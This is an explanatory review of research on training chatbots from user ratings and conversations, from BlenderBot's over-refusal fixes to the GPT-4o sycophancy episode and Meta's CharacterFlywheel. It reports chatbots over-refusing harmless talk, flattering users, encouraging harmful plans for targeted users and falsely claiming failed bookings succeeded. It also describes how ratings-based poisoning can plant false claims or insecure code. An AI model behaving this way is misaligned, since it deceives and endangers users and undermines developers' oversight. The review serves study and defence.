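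Treating unsafe replies as bad examples in the CRINGE loss made the model write incoherent messages. The loss penalized unsafe replies without providing a good answer to a hostile message. After an ordinary mistake, one of the model's other likely words may well be better, but when a user is goading the bot into agreeing with an insult, most of the likely next words may also lead to an unsafe reply.

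Xu and colleagues therefore returned to baked-in safety, the method from their 2020 study. Wherever the bot had written something unsafe on the website, they trained the model to answer "This seems to be a sensitive subject. Can we talk about something else?" instead. The model became almost perfectly safe, but its reward score fell from 90.4% to 39.7% because it had learned to give the refusal in harmless conversations too.

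This is over-refusal. As the table shows, a safety score alone cannot detect it, because a bot that always changes the subject gets 100%. The researchers attribute the problem to how often the sentence appears in training. When thousands of examples have the same answer, a model can reduce its training loss by making that answer more likely everywhere, without learning what the conversations had in common. The sentence is also unrelated to the message before it, so it does little to help the model learn which subjects call for it.

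To connect refusals to the conversation, the researchers used a program to pick out a name or subject from the visitor's last message and insert it into one of several templates. A refusal might read "Talking about [subject] in this context seems to be a sensitive subject. Can we talk about something else?" This brought the reward score back to 87.7% with no loss of safety. Word overlap was still lower than before (15.59 against 17.48), which suggests the model was still refusing too often.

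The researchers then taught the model where not to refuse by attaching refusals to harmless conversations and marking those refusals as bad examples for the CRINGE loss. Because the training data now rewarded refusals only in hostile conversations, the model could no longer do well just by refusing often. The reward score returned to 90.4% and word overlap to 17.18, while 99.6% of replies in the most hostile conversations were safe. Adding the unsafe replies as bad examples made little difference, because the model had already learned what to say instead.

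The experiment clearly demonstrates how to fix over-refusal, but its figures probably overstate the improvement. The same safety classifier chose which replies to replace during training and later judged the model's replies, so the model could learn to satisfy it without becoming equally safe by a person's standards. The researchers inferred the amount of over-refusal from the quality scores, which would miss a bot that refuses only when certain subjects come up. The templates could create this problem. For instance, the bot might tell a visitor who mentions being Muslim that Islam "seems to be a sensitive subject", which is itself insulting and which a classifier of rude words would not catch.

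It is also unclear how much of this reached BlenderBot 3x. Xu and colleagues describe the 175-billion-parameter model's training in detail but don't say whether it included the refusals. Their claim that BlenderBot 3x is safer in challenging situations rests mainly on the automatic tests of the small model and a handful of flags from the public, since the crowdworkers tested the large model only on conversations that had been safe so far.

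### Learning without ratings

The reward model needed crowdworkers to label thousands of messages. Pang and colleagues avoided this labeling by choosing among the chatbot's drafts according to how visitors had responded to its messages. They tested whether a visitor replied, whether the reply was long or joyful, and several other signals. Crowdworkers compared 200 pairs of replies for most signals, but 100 for "visitor replied" and "reply of 5 words or more". The table's final column shows how often a language model judged that the bot's message asked the other person for information.

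| Signal | New reply won | Ordinary reply won | Asked for information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | – | – | 32.5% |
| Visitor replied | 32.0% | 33.0% | 47.5% |
| Reply of 5 words or more | 36.0% | 31.0% | 56.0% |
| Reply of 20 words or more | 43.0% | 31.0% | 46.0% |
| Positive or neutral reply of 5 words or more | 37.5% | 29.0% | 60.0% |
| Positive reply of 5 words or more | 38.0% | 31.5% | 41.0% |
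| Joyful reply of 5 words or more | 36.5% | 27.0% | 49.0% |

Only the 20-word and joy signals beat the ordinary model by a statistically significant margin, though the positive-or-neutral signal came close. Pang and colleagues collected the second hundred judgements only for signals that had done well in the first hundred, which tends to exaggerate those signals' leads.

Some of the gain also came from choosing among many drafts. A system that picked the draft to which the chatbot assigned the highest probability, without using feedback from visitors, led the ordinary model by 3 points, which could be chance. Measured against that system instead of the ordinary model, the 20-word signal's lead fell from 12 points to 7.5, and the joy signal's lead fell from 9.5 to 4.

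Rewarding the bot for getting any reply from a visitor probably failed because the classifier had little room to prefer one draft to another. It gave the ordinary model's replies an average score of 0.957 out of 1 and the chosen ones 0.999. Predicting whether a visitor would write 20 words was easier (76% accurate on a balanced test, compared with 68% for any reply) and left far more room, with average scores of 0.33 and 0.71. The researchers also tried to predict how much a visitor would write in the rest of the conversation, but gave up because the classifiers never reached 60% accuracy. One message seems to affect how long somebody stays less than that person's mood and free time do.

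Training on any of the signals made the bot ask more questions, which is an easy way to get an answer. With the positive-or-neutral signal, it asked questions in 60% of its messages, nearly twice as often as before, and 8% of its messages were off-topic questions, up from 3%. Someone who has answered six questions in a row may not like another, even a friendly one that a judge reading a single reply might like.

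The gains did not depend on the worse behaviour. When Pang and colleagues removed the replies that the language model had marked as off topic, controversial, unfriendly or insincere and recounted the crowdworkers' votes, the 20-word signal's lead grew from 12 points to about 16, and the joy signal's from 9.5 to about 17. Adding a safety classifier to the choice of replies might therefore have kept most of the benefit. Pang and colleagues also suggested releasing such a model to the public again, because users' reactions might show that it was asking too many questions, but they did not try this.

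## User ratings in later chatbots, from late 2022 to 2026

### Galactica and ChatGPT

While visitors were still talking to BlenderBot 3, another team at Meta released a public demo of Galactica, a language model for scientists whose training data included 48 million scientific papers. Meta claimed that it could summarise academic papers, solve maths problems and write encyclopedia articles, according to Computing's *Meta pulls Galactica language model three days after launch*. It could also write fluent nonsense, such as a fake study, described by Gizmodo, about the benefits of eating crushed glass. On 17 November 2022, two days after the launch, the team paused the demo and offered the models only to researchers who asked for them, according to *Meta Halts Academic Paper Generator AI Demo After 3 Days* (2022).

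The Galactica team had also hoped to learn from the public. Willison (2023) quotes Ross Taylor, a member of the team, who explained a year after the launch that the demo was partly meant to find out which scientific questions people would ask, because this would be useful for later training. Taylor admitted that a team of eight was overstretched and had released "a base model without checks". (A base model has been through pre-training but not the later training that teaches it to answer people.) BlenderBot 3's safety classifier would probably not have saved Galactica, since an invented study contains no abuse. BlenderBot 3 had stayed online after producing antisemitic replies, but Meta had presented it as a chatbot that would make mistakes, whereas Galactica was meant to help scientists, who need true statements.

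OpenAI released ChatGPT two weeks after the Galactica demo, as a retrospective on AIPressRoom pointed out, and kept it online. By April 2025, 500 million people used it each week. In a post that month, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI confirmed that it uses users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to train its models.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company fine-tunes a pre-trained model on good replies written by people or by existing models, then applies reinforcement learning. In that stage, the model writes replies, several reward signals score them, and training makes the high-scoring replies more likely. The signals measure, among other things, whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. OpenAI retrains in batches, as Meta did for BlenderBot 3x. When the post appeared, OpenAI had released five major updates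 since May 2024 to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. Neither post explains how the company screens ratings for trolls.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o. The changes included fresher data, better use of what ChatGPT remembered about each user, and a new reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The rollout finished the next day. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users and agreed with them too readily, and it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

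OpenAI watched the reactions for two days, and by Sunday 27 April the problem was clear. That night the company changed the system prompt, the instructions that the model reads before each conversation, to reduce the flattery quickly without changing the weights. On Monday OpenAI began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

According to OpenAI, the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". The company did not publish the weights of its signals, but an example with invented numbers shows how this can happen even if every user rates honestly. Suppose the primary signal scores a candid reply 0.3 higher than a flattering one, and the signal from users' ratings scores the flattering reply 0.5 higher. If the primary signal has 90% of the weight, the candid reply leads by 0.9 × 0.3 − 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.22. If its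 weight falls to 60%, the result is 0.6 × 0.3 − 0.4 × 0.5 = −0.02, and training starts to favour flattery.

It is uncertain how much the ratings contributed to the problem. In its first post, OpenAI stated that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". Its second post, on 2 May, was more cautious, giving an early assessment that each change had looked beneficial individually and that user feedback had "likely" amplified the shift. OpenAI did not report in either post that it had retrained the model without the new signal, which would have tested the signal's effect directly.

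The filters that Meta's researchers had developed against trolls would not have helped. If most users enjoy being told that their plan is brilliant, the classifier behind such a filter learns to rate flattering replies as good and to treat users who object to them as unreliable. The people who clicked thumbs-up were helpers in the sense used by Ju and colleagues. They accurately reported that they liked a reply, but the developers needed to know whether it was good for the user.

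OpenAI's tests before launch had missed the problem for a similar reason. In an A/B test, the company gave the new model to a small group of users and compared their ratings, preferences and usage with those of people on the old one. The results were good, but training had rewarded the model for pleasing users, so a test of whether it pleased them was not an independent check. The automatic tests also had good results, but none of those used to decide on a launch measured sycophancy. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI launched it anyway because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

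Afterwards the company promised to treat behaviour and personality problems as reasons to stop a launch, even when the A/B results look good. It added tests for sycophancy, gave more weight to the judgement of people who try the model by hand, and planned an optional early-testing phase for some updates. It also intended to give long-term satisfaction more weight in the feedback it collects. This last change is the hardest, because a user may give bad advice a thumbs-up months before its consequences appear.

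### Models that learn whom to manipulate

Six months before that update, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested what happens when developers repeatedly train a chatbot on ratings that users give for the wrong reasons. They started with Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an 8-billion-parameter model that had already had safety training. Other language models played the users and rated its replies. After each round, the researchers trained the chatbot on the best- and worst-rated conversations and collected new ones with the updated version.

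They used a method called KTO (Kahneman-Tversky Optimization), which can learn directly from thumbs ratings. For one rated reply, the loss is

loss = 1 − σ(f × β × (r − z))

where f is 1 for a thumbs-up and −1 for a thumbs-down, and σ squeezes its input into the range from 0 to 1. The number r is the logarithm of how much more likely the reply has become than it was under a fixed reference model. The term z measures how far the new model has moved from the reference overall, and β controls how sharply the loss responds. If β is 1 and z is close to 0, tripling the probability of a liked reply lowers its loss from 0.5 to 0.25. Cutting the probability of a disliked reply to a third has the same effect. Nothing in the formula depends on why the person clicked.

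The researchers built four kinds of conversation, with 128,000 different starting points:

- In therapy-like conversations, users wanted to do something harmful, such as taking drugs, and liked replies that encouraged them.
- In booking conversations, the chatbot's booking tool failed, and users who could not see this gave poor ratings when they heard about the error.
- In advice conversations, users were unsure whether to try something harmful and gave better ratings later if they had gone ahead and enjoyed it.
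- In political conversations, users liked replies that agreed with them.

Within a few rounds, the chatbot learned to encourage the harmful plans, claim that failed bookings had succeeded and agree with extreme political views, despite its earlier safety training. The same happened with Google's Gemma-2 models, which had up to 27 billion parameters.

In a second experiment, Williams and colleagues had only some therapy users reward harmful encouragement, while the rest preferred sound advice. Even when only 2% of users rewarded harmful encouragement, the chatbot learned to recognise them from background information in the conversation. It encouraged their harmful plans and behaved properly with everyone else.

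In a simplified version, a chatbot that always gives sound advice pleases 98% of users, one that always encourages harm pleases 2%, and one that tells the two groups apart pleases all of them. Because training rewards the model for pleasing users, it pushes the model to tell them apart. The improvement is only two percentage points, so an average over all users would hardly reveal it. The 2% model scored the same as the original on standard tests for toxicity and sycophancy. Two percent of ChatGPT's weekly users in April 2025 would have been 10 million people.

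The researchers tried two safeguards. Adding ordinary safety examples, up to 75% of the training data, reduced the harmful behaviour only a little but made the models look better on safety tests. Using a separate language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped, but no version of this filter worked best in every setting. In the booking conversations, the chatbot stopped lying that bookings had succeeded and began to talk people out of booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. The filter was worse at recognising this as harmful. User-based filtering would not solve the problem either, because these users are not trying to sabotage anything.

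The study's main weakness is that all the users were artificial. Williams and colleagues chose situations where they expected trouble, and they concede that the advice conversations were unrealistic. Trials with real people would have been expensive and, for conversations about drugs or violence, hard to justify. The experiments show that this kind of training can produce targeted manipulation, but not how often it happens in products. The GPT-4o episode makes the concern more practical, because OpenAI found that in some cases ChatGPT's memory of a user made the flattery worse. A chatbot could use stored notes about a person to pick out targets, as the chatbot in the experiment did with background information.

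### Thanks for a failure

The booking conversations also show that an honest user can give a wrong rating because they can't see part of the result. Kongsilp (2026), in *Learning through Discernment*, studied this problem over many rounds of training. Small models, with 0.6 or 1.7 billion parameters, did 30 tasks a day for simulated users. Each night the system fine-tuned a small add-on to the model on the day's attempts that a judge had accepted. This was still batch retraining, with very small and frequent batches.

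One of the judges Kongsilp used was a separate model that read the user's reaction and decided whether the attempt had succeeded. On a simulated shopping site, an early version mistook polite remarks such as "thanks for trying" for approval, and three of five runs collapsed after the model trained on these failed attempts on the first night. A later version first checked whether the user had given a clear verdict and ignored the reaction if not. For two weeks, four of five runs stayed close to a model that learned from the true outcomes. But few reactions were clear enough to use, and by day 60 the advantage over a model that judged its own work had disappeared.

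In a second set of tasks, the simulated customers talked to a service agent but could not see whether it had made the changes they wanted. The judge read their reactions correctly, but 80% of the attempts it passed on for training were failures for which the customer had thanked the agent. Across 97 two-week runs on the shopping site, those with a larger share of failures in their training data tended to have worse final results (a correlation of −0.81).

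These small models were trained on very few examples, so they were more fragile than a commercial chatbot. The lesson about thanks still applies to a system that learns from pleasant replies, as Pang and colleagues had tried with BlenderBot 3's conversations. A visitor who asked when an old roller coaster closed and got a wrong date might answer "great, thanks!", which would not reveal the mistake.

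### Planting false claims through ratings

Hostile users also remain a danger. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) examined whether one person with an ordinary account could teach a model something false using only questions and ratings. Such a user cannot write the training text, because the developer trains on the model's own replies. But the user can ask questions that sometimes lead the model to write the false statement, then give a thumbs-up to the replies that contain it.

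The researchers simulated this with Zephyr, an open model with 7 billion parameters. They trained it with KTO on 2,000 rated replies, 10% of which came from the attacker. In one test, they invented an animal and had the model choose between a false description of it and a statement that it does not exist. The model chose the false description 5% of the time before training and 51% to 65% afterwards, depending on the form of the attack. In another test, the share of false choices about financial news rose from 34% to 80.7%. The model's score on a short test of general knowledge barely changed, so a routine check would not have revealed the attack.

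Even with about 100 poisoned examples among 10,000 ordinary ones, the model still chose the false financial news 73% of the time. Hillel and colleagues concluded that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share. They suggest this is because the attacker's ratings all push in the same direction, while ordinary ratings concern other subjects and so do not cancel them. A hundred false ratings would have been about 0.1% of those that BlenderBot 3's visitors gave.

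The results were much weaker when the model had to answer in its own words, as a chatbot does. With between 1,000 and 5,000 training examples, up to 40% of them poisoned, it went back to its original answers about the invented animal and the news. Even with 5,000 poisoned examples out of 10,000, only 16% of its answers contained the false claim. The exception was insecure computer code. After the standard attack, with 200 poisoned examples, 60% of the programs the model wrote included a setting that switches off a security check. The model had presumably seen such code in pre-training, and it is easier to make a model repeat something it has already learned than to teach it a new fact.

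The researchers also claim that the attack works equally well with DPO, which trains on pairs of replies. Their figures don't support this, because the false choice appeared in only 11% of the multiple-choice tests and 5% of the open answers. The training method may therefore matter a good deal. The study did not include any commercial chatbots, which may have safeguards that outsiders cannot see.

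Hillel and colleagues call for developers to audit and filter users' feedback, and they reported the weakness to major companies, but they tested no defence in their main experiments. Earlier work on trolls suggests that user-based filtering is promising. It should have more evidence to use here, since an attacker who submits a hundred ratings from one account leaves a far longer record than an ordinary visitor. Limiting how many ratings from one account can enter the training data would be simpler. But an attacker could spread the ratings over many accounts. A filter that relies on other people's labels also has none to compare if nobody else asks about the subject, which is why gaslight trolls succeeded in SafetyMix. For claims about the world, developers would also need to check the liked replies against reliable sources.

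### What people's follow-up messages can teach

Most people who are unhappy with a reply write another message instead of clicking a rating button. In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) used a language model to sort users' messages in WildChat, a public collection of more than a million conversations with ChatGPT. Of these messages, 26.5% were attempts to get a better answer that also gave some feedback, such as a request for more detail. Only 1.25% expressed praise. Most of the research group worked at Meta, and Jing Xu, the second author, had led the BlenderBot 3x paper.

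The group used the follow-up messages to create training pairs. A model rewrote its earlier reply in response to the user's complaint, and the researchers used DPO to train it to prefer the rewrite. In a second method, which did not use complaints, a language model summarised each user's preferences from past conversations. The chatbot then wrote 64 replies to a request, and a reward model used the summary to pick the best and worst as a training pair.

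The researchers tested the trained models on conversations that they had kept out of training, using another language model to compare each reply with ChatGPT's original one:

| Training of the 8-billion-parameter Llama model | Preferred to ChatGPT's reply |
|---|---|
| None beyond the released model | 32.5% |
| Rewrites that ignored the user's feedback | 46.3% |
| Rewrites guided by the user's feedback | 52.0% |
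| Reward model without the user's history | 47.9% |
| Reward model with the user's history | 51.3% |

In a smaller test, ten people compared replies from the trained models with those of the original Llama model and preferred the trained ones 72.6% and 74.0% of the time.

The table also shows that training on rewrites raised the result by 19.5 points, 13.8 of them without using the complaints. The complaints added the other 5.7 points, and the user's history added 3.4. The original users had complained about ChatGPT's replies, but the researchers replaced those replies with Llama's, so some complaints may no longer have applied. The feedback might have helped more if the replies had matched.

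Quality control mattered far more than either. The researchers dropped every rewrite that an existing reward model scored below the original reply, along with other poor examples. With this filtering, the rewrites improved the model by 23.4 points on their test of real conversations, compared with 2.5 points without it. Jin and colleagues attribute the noise in raw conversations to harmful feedback, contradictory requests and poor questions. As with BlenderBot 3x, the public's messages were of little use until a model trained on other judgements had selected from them.

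Training data from 1,268 people also gave better results than the same amount from ten, which supports the old argument for collecting conversations from the public. But the summaries of users' preferences have a disadvantage that the researchers did not test. A reward model that scores answers by each person's preferences would favor statistics for someone who wants them in every answer, but it would equally favor calling a dangerous plan a good idea for someone who wants to hear that.

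Liu, Zhang and Choi, in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, obtained less consistent results from similar data, which came from WildChat and a site where people compare chatbots. On the comparison site, much of the praise was for replies in which the chatbot had broken its own rules at the user's request. A developer who trained on every expression of thanks would reward those replies. Unlike the users in the polite failures of Kongsilp's experiment, these users knew what they had received and were sincerely pleased with it.

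The table gives their results for Vicuna, an open model with 7 billion parameters, after training on WildChat conversations. MT-Bench consists of short questions and WildBench of longer, more complex ones. A language model graded the answers, using a separate scale for each benchmark.

| Training | MT-Bench | WildBench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 26.0 |
| Replies labelled good or bad from users' reactions (KTO) | 6.15 | 24.3 |
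| A stronger model's new answers to random requests | 6.19 | 28.7 |
| Its new answers to requests where users had complained | 6.38 | 28.0 |
| Its new answers, written with the complaint in view | 6.86 | 23.4 |

Training only on users' approval or disapproval barely changed the first score and lowered the second. Training on answers that took the user's complaint into account gave the best result on short questions and the worst on long ones. Liu and colleagues suggest that WildBench's requests are already precise, so a model that has learned to guess unstated wishes may follow them less closely. Their best result on the harder test came from copying a stronger model's answers to random requests, without any feedback.

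These results are compatible with those of Jin and colleagues, who filtered heavily, used DPO and judged success partly by how well a reply suited a particular person. Liu and colleagues tested whether the model improved in general. A complaint such as "make it shorter" reflects one user's reaction to one reply and may not apply to anyone else.

Another difficulty is that many follow-up messages contain no feedback. In WildChat, 40% of messages were new requests. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) presents a method for training directly on follow-ups. Its training signal falls almost to zero when the next message is unrelated to the reply. Developers could therefore skip the separate step of sorting messages, but the method would not detect false or misguided feedback, because that feedback is related to the reply.

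### Fifteen versions of Meta's character chatbots

Meta has also published the fullest public account of a company training successive chatbots on its users' conversations. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes the models behind the characters that people can create and talk to on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The researchers, including Jason Weston, who had worked on the self-feeding chatbot in 2019, built 15 versions of the models between January 2024 and April 2025. The first seven came before the public launch in July 2024, so only the last eight could learn from the public's conversations.

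For each new version, the team selected recent conversations, removed those that failed privacy and safety checks, and pruned near-duplicates. It capped each character's share of the data at 3% so that a few popular characters could not dominate. Trained annotators then compared alternative replies, and the team trained a reward model on their choices. The team trained the chatbot with fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning, then ran an A/B test on real users.

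The team recorded five kinds of user reaction: whether users continued the conversation within ten minutes, a "love" emoji, a thumbs-up, a thumbs-down and written feedback. It trained models to predict them, but found only two, continuing and thumbs-up, reliable enough to use. It used these only to help choose example replies for fine-tuning. For reinforcement learning, the main reward came from annotators' choices, because users' reactions remained noisy "despite extensive filtering". The team had millions of interactions, so a lack of data does not explain this choice. Nie and colleagues consider the use of such signals in reinforcement learning an open research question.

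The conversations themselves were more valuable. The researchers trained two copies of the same model, one on conversations with the latest version and the other on conversations with earlier versions. In an A/B test, among people who used the chatbot at all, those given the first copy used it 10.6% more. Since only the conversations differed, this is good evidence for the central idea behind BlenderBot 3, that a chatbot gains from fresh conversations with its own users.

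Reward models also went out of date. One trained on comparisons up to September 2024 matched annotators' choices in 72.5% of that month's comparisons but only 57.2% of October's. Guessing would give 50%. Its successor, trained on the October data, reached 72.1% on October's comparisons. The researchers kept their instructions to annotators largely the same, so the drop probably reflects changes in the conversations and in the replies being compared.

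Seven of the eight versions after the launch increased use in week-long A/B tests. The exception, version 12, reduced use per active person by 2.9% and shows how training can exploit a reward model. The reward model trained on public conversations scored version 12's replies above its predecessor's 70.7% of the time, compared with the usual 50% to 65%. A second reward model, trained on internal conversations, did so only 43.7% of the time. Version 12 also used far more emojis. The team now treats a large gap between the two models' win rates as a warning and aims for a win rate of about 60%, because a higher one suggests that the chatbot has learned to write replies that score well rather than replies that people like.

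Some of the growth came from new features, such as the ability to send pictures, which alone raised the number of people taking part by 1.7%. A bigger concern is that Meta's team set out to increase use, and its tests measured that. OpenAI, by contrast, had wanted ratings to indicate helpfulness and found that they also rewarded flattery. The Meta team's list of its most important checks includes refusals, preachiness and emojis, but not flattery or emotional dependence. Between the first and last versions, the share of replies with a positive tone rose from about 45% to 60%, which the researchers count as an improvement. It may be one, but the share would also rise if the chatbot were becoming more sycophantic, and a week of higher use would not distinguish the two.
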